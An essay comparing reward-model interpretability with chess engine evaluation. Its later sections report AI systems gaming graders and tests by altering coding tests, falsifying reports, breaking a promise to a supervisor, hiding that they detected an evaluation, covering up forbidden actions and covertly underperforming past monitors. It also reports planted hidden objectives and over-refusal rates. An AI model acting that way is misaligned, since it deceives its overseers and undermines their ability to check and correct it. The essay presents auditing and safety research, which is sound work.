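| RewardBench category | ArmoRM | The single-score model it was built on |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9% | 99.4% |
| Hard chat | 76.8% | 65.1% |
| Safety | 92.2% | 87.8% |
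| Reasoning | 97.3% | 86.4% |
| Older test sets (half weight) | 74.3% | 74.9% |
| Overall | 89.0 | 83.6 |

This fits Rudin's claim that a readable model need not be less accurate, but ArmoRM's extra training data may account for much of the gain. ArmoRM learned from detailed ratings in eight datasets and then from ten sets of paired responses. A single-score model trained on all of that data might have done as well.

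ArmoRM's scores are also harder to interpret than Stockfish's handcrafted terms. Stockfish calculated mobility with code that counted squares, so an auditor could trace the result. ArmoRM's helpfulness score is a large network's prediction of how a rater would judge helpfulness. An auditor can see that this score raised the total but can't break it into subterms to find out what made the answer seem helpful.

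*reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for inspecting reward models, compares ArmoRM with Skywork, a reward model of the same depth that gives a single score. It measures how far into each network the difference between the scores of two responses first reaches half its final size. In Skywork this happens about 90% of the way through, whatever the kind of preference. In ArmoRM it happens earlier on average but varies greatly from pair to pair, which the paper attributes to ArmoRM's separate objectives and changing weights. So an auditor who finds where ArmoRM forms one judgement can't assume that it forms the next in the same place. Similarly, the features that matter in Leela's network change from move to move.

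ArmoRM needs datasets in which somebody has rated each quality separately. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) avoids this by training on ordinary pairs of responses. Its reward model has several components, called experts, and the training favours experts that specialise. People then interpret each expert by the subjects that activate it. The data are cheaper to collect, but people name the experts after training, as Stéphane Nicolet did when he called part of Stockfish's network "positional".

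### Written rules beside a learned score

OpenAI's rule-based rewards resemble the cornered bishop term that Stockfish's developers added to the network's score in 2021 as a repair. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted a language model to refuse dangerous requests politely and to answer safe ones. Human ratings had not worked well for teaching this. Some raters, for example, preferred replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries.

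The researchers broke their policy into yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". Another language model, the grader, estimates the probability φ that each statement is true. A weighted sum of these probabilities, and of a few broader ratings derived from them, is added to the learned score:

total reward = reward model's score + w1φ1 + w2φ2 + … + wNφN

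N is between 18 and 23, depending on whether the right response is to comply, to refuse briefly or to refuse with sympathy. To set the weights, the researchers generated replies of known quality. For every pair in which the policy ranks reply A above reply B, the fitting procedure tries to reduce

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of B − total reward of A)

Suppose the reward model scores a polite refusal 1.5 and a judgmental one 2.0. The loss is 1 + 2.0 − 1.5 = 1.5. If "judgmental" has a weight of −2, and the grader's probability for it is 5% on the polite refusal and 95% on the judgmental one, the totals become 1.4 and 0.1, and the loss falls to zero. Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

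Human evaluators then compared three language models without knowing which was which.

| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is a kind of average that is high only if both percentages are high. The model trained with rules had the highest F1, but someone who mainly wants to avoid disallowed content would choose the model trained on human ratings, which produced none. In chess, one would choose the version with the higher Elo. The three models scored between 74.4% and 75.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with margins of about a point, so any loss in general ability was small.

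These results match what happened when chess evaluations were corrected. Written rules allowed a precise repair because the researchers could state what they wanted, whereas training on more human judgements had wider side effects. In the first run with human safety ratings, the language model refused every safe request in the evaluation. The ratings contained too few cases in which a needless refusal ranked low, just as Stockfish's early training data contained no Chess960 positions. Mu and colleagues also added written rules to an overcautious reward model trained on outdated safety data, and needless refusals fell by 10% while safety improved.

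The cornered bishop term always stayed outside Stockfish's network. Rule-based rewards, by contrast, change the language model's weights during training, so the model keeps the correction when it answers users without the rules.

A written rule also depends on the accuracy of the grader that applies it. On 518 hand-labelled replies, the largest grader judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%, whereas Stockfish's code could recognise a doubled pawn without error. Grader errors also made the repair harder to check than in chess. The graders used in training did much of the automatic scoring too, so a mistake could go unnoticed in both. The researchers therefore added outside safety classifiers and the human evaluation in the table.

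### Breaking down what raters reward

A reward model's training data can be easier to audit than Stockfish's, which now comes mostly from another network. An auditor can study the raters' choices between texts before anyone trains on them.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) examines preference data with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each text by a small number of active features, much like the substitutes that Lin and colleagues trained for Leela's layers. Across seven preference datasets, a small number of readable features account for most of the signal. In an earlier related paper, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, five to ten plain-language concepts account for much of the signal in six datasets. One of these concepts is that a response has several paragraphs with headers. A developer who wants to reward helpfulness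 could use this kind of analysis to check how much of the data rewards layout.

Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those its raters express. If both responses in every pair are polite, the raters' choices can't show whether they prefer politeness, however many pairs there are.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) condenses a preference dataset into written principles and tests them by asking AI annotators to apply them. The principles are a prose surrogate that people can inspect for biases in the raters' choices.

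Preference data seem to break down into readable parts more easily than Stockfish's evaluation did, but these studies describe only the raters' choices. A reward model trained on those choices may learn something else from them, as Peter Österlund's tuner apparently did when it penalised queens on b7.

Fewer results describe what happens inside trained reward models, and they look much like the chess results. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) finds too many features for people to interpret by hand, so GPT-4o describes each one from the texts that activate it. One feature responds to calculations and programming, and another to privacy, respect and responsible communication. In *SparseRM* (2025), which builds a reward model from such features, four of the ten most prominent features for a test of truthfulness concern whether a statement is correct. The other six include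 features for joking and concluding remarks.

*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) is more cautious. The average activity of its features differs by only about 0.1 between high-reward and low-reward answers, and the difference is spread over many features. One feature clearly responds to mathematical symbols. Another responds to words such as "think", "remember" and "must", but also to common function words, so its label is only suggestive. The paper doesn't claim that either feature causes good reasoning. Similarly, in Leela's network, simple features fitted their labels almost perfectly, but tactical ones did not.

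### Letting people edit the inferences

Someone who disagreed with Stockfish's old evaluation could change the value of a single concept. The closest recent experiment on human preferences lets people correct a model's conclusions about what they prefer. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model write reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condense the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions. One dimension for films is emotional depth, where *Meet the Spartans* is at the low end and *The Color Purple* is at the high end. For each dimension, they found a matching direction in the 4,096 numbers that another network uses to represent an option.

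A person who picks *The Color Purple* might then see a statement that they love emotional films. If they chose it for the director, they can change "love" to "indifferent". The model estimates the person's preferences, θ, by minimising

error in predicting the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

θ̄ contains the preferences implied by the person's edits, and μ sets how strongly those edits count. The term with λ keeps all preferences moderate unless the choices support strong ones.

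In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the named dimensions predicted new choices better than random directions did. Edits could improve the predictions further, and people consistently preferred the edited profiles. So it is possible to recover some control over individual concepts after training. But the preference model in these experiments was a weighted sum with at most 15 weights, and nobody has shown that the same edits would work on a full reward model.

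The dimensions also leave out most of the variation among the options. They capture 14–17% of it for moral dilemmas, films and wines, and 6% for language model responses. These figures aren't comparable to the 50% or 75% for Stockfish's thirteen terms, because Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much options differ in the network's representation, and most of those differences may not affect anyone's choice. But even the best possible 15 directions would have captured only about 40% of the variation in language model responses. The dimensions people could name captured far less than that, although they reached about half of the possible maximum in the other three areas. Open-ended answers seem harder to describe with a short list of dimensions than films or wines.

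### Searching for a planted objective

Chess auditors can check a score against endgame tables, but they have no list of the rules a network uses, so they can't tell whether they have found every rule. AI researchers can get around this by training a known rule into a model and checking whether an audit finds it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do whatever it had learned reward models favour, including things no user would want. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of them identified the hidden objective, using features from inside the network, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed.

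This result is better than the closest one from game-playing programs, because researchers studying KataGo needed an adversary to show them where to look, while these teams started with only a suspicion. But the training data included documents describing the preferences that the model later exploited, and there may be no such documents when a fault arises by accident.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that produces its readings as text. It uses two copies of the language model under study. One turns a list of the model's internal numbers into a written description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. The pair is trained to make the recovered numbers close to the originals. Neither copy gets a list of concepts to look for, so the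 tool avoids the main weakness of the chess probes, which could only find concepts that people had already chosen.

AI agents with this tool did better than agents without it on a benchmark that has them investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, and they could succeed even without the model's training data. Anthropic also used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model had detected that it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this.

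The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even understandable, only that the second copy can rebuild the numbers from them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings about Claude with independent methods. The chess studies support that precaution, since the finding about the g2 pawn in Leela's network was convincing mainly because two methods agreed.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

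Some faults don't show in ordinary behaviour. A language model may do what its developers want because they want it, or because it expects a reward from the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Both kinds of model act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart.

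They take two copies of a language model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and the developer prefers single ones. The other copy's documents reverse this. The documents never show an AI system acting on either preference. Both copies then write code, and the researchers compare how often each uses double quotation marks:

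gap = rate when the grader wants them − rate when the developer wants them

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers usually convert both rates to log-odds, ln(rate / (1 − rate)), before subtracting, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

Simpler versions had failed. When the documents described only one party's preference, models assumed that the other parties shared it. When the researchers stated a preference in the prompt, some models recognised the prompt as a test and chose what they thought the testers wanted to see.

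To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party: the grader, the users or the developer's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four test settings. The researchers attribute this to that model's weak training, which is plausible but also avoids faulting their method.

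They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in a training run that had no safety training. The grader's influence on the model grew over the run, while the relative influence of the other parties changed much less. Since this held for trivial matters such as quotation marks, the researchers expected later versions to be more willing to break a promise if they believed the grader would reward it. They tested this by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool that it needed to finish its task.

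| Belief instilled by the documents | Early version breaks the promise | Late version breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. So the researchers used a harmless habit to predict a serious failure before they observed that failure. After the switch to networks, Stockfish's developers could predict failures mainly by noticing that an input was missing. Likewise, the prediction about o3 came from a controlled change in what the model had learned, not from reading the network.

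The method also flagged two models that Højmark and colleagues had not trained. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, supplied both models, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks by altering the tests. One, a version of gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The other, a version of Kimi K2.5, shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for its unmodified model.

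This experiment resembles taking a piece off the board and evaluating the position again, and it has a similar weakness. Training on the documents produces a new model, which may differ from the original in more than one belief. A gap near zero is also hard to interpret, because the training may not have changed the model's belief. The evidence that the tendency grows comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

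This fault has no counterpart in chess, because a chess network can't distinguish a test from a match. A language model's good test results may depend on the model's estimate of what the test rewards, which weakens testing, the only check that remained fully usable in chess after the switch to learned evaluation.

### What laboratories do with these tools

For several years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to break models down into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. The team now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Google DeepMind's team described a similar change from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress by results in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

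The change is partly a response to the models themselves. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what it writes may miss more of it. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

Fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, as it has for Leela's much smaller network. Translating internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. OpenAI reported a related problem in November 2026. Its monitors had mostly missed a model's covert underperformance on safety research.
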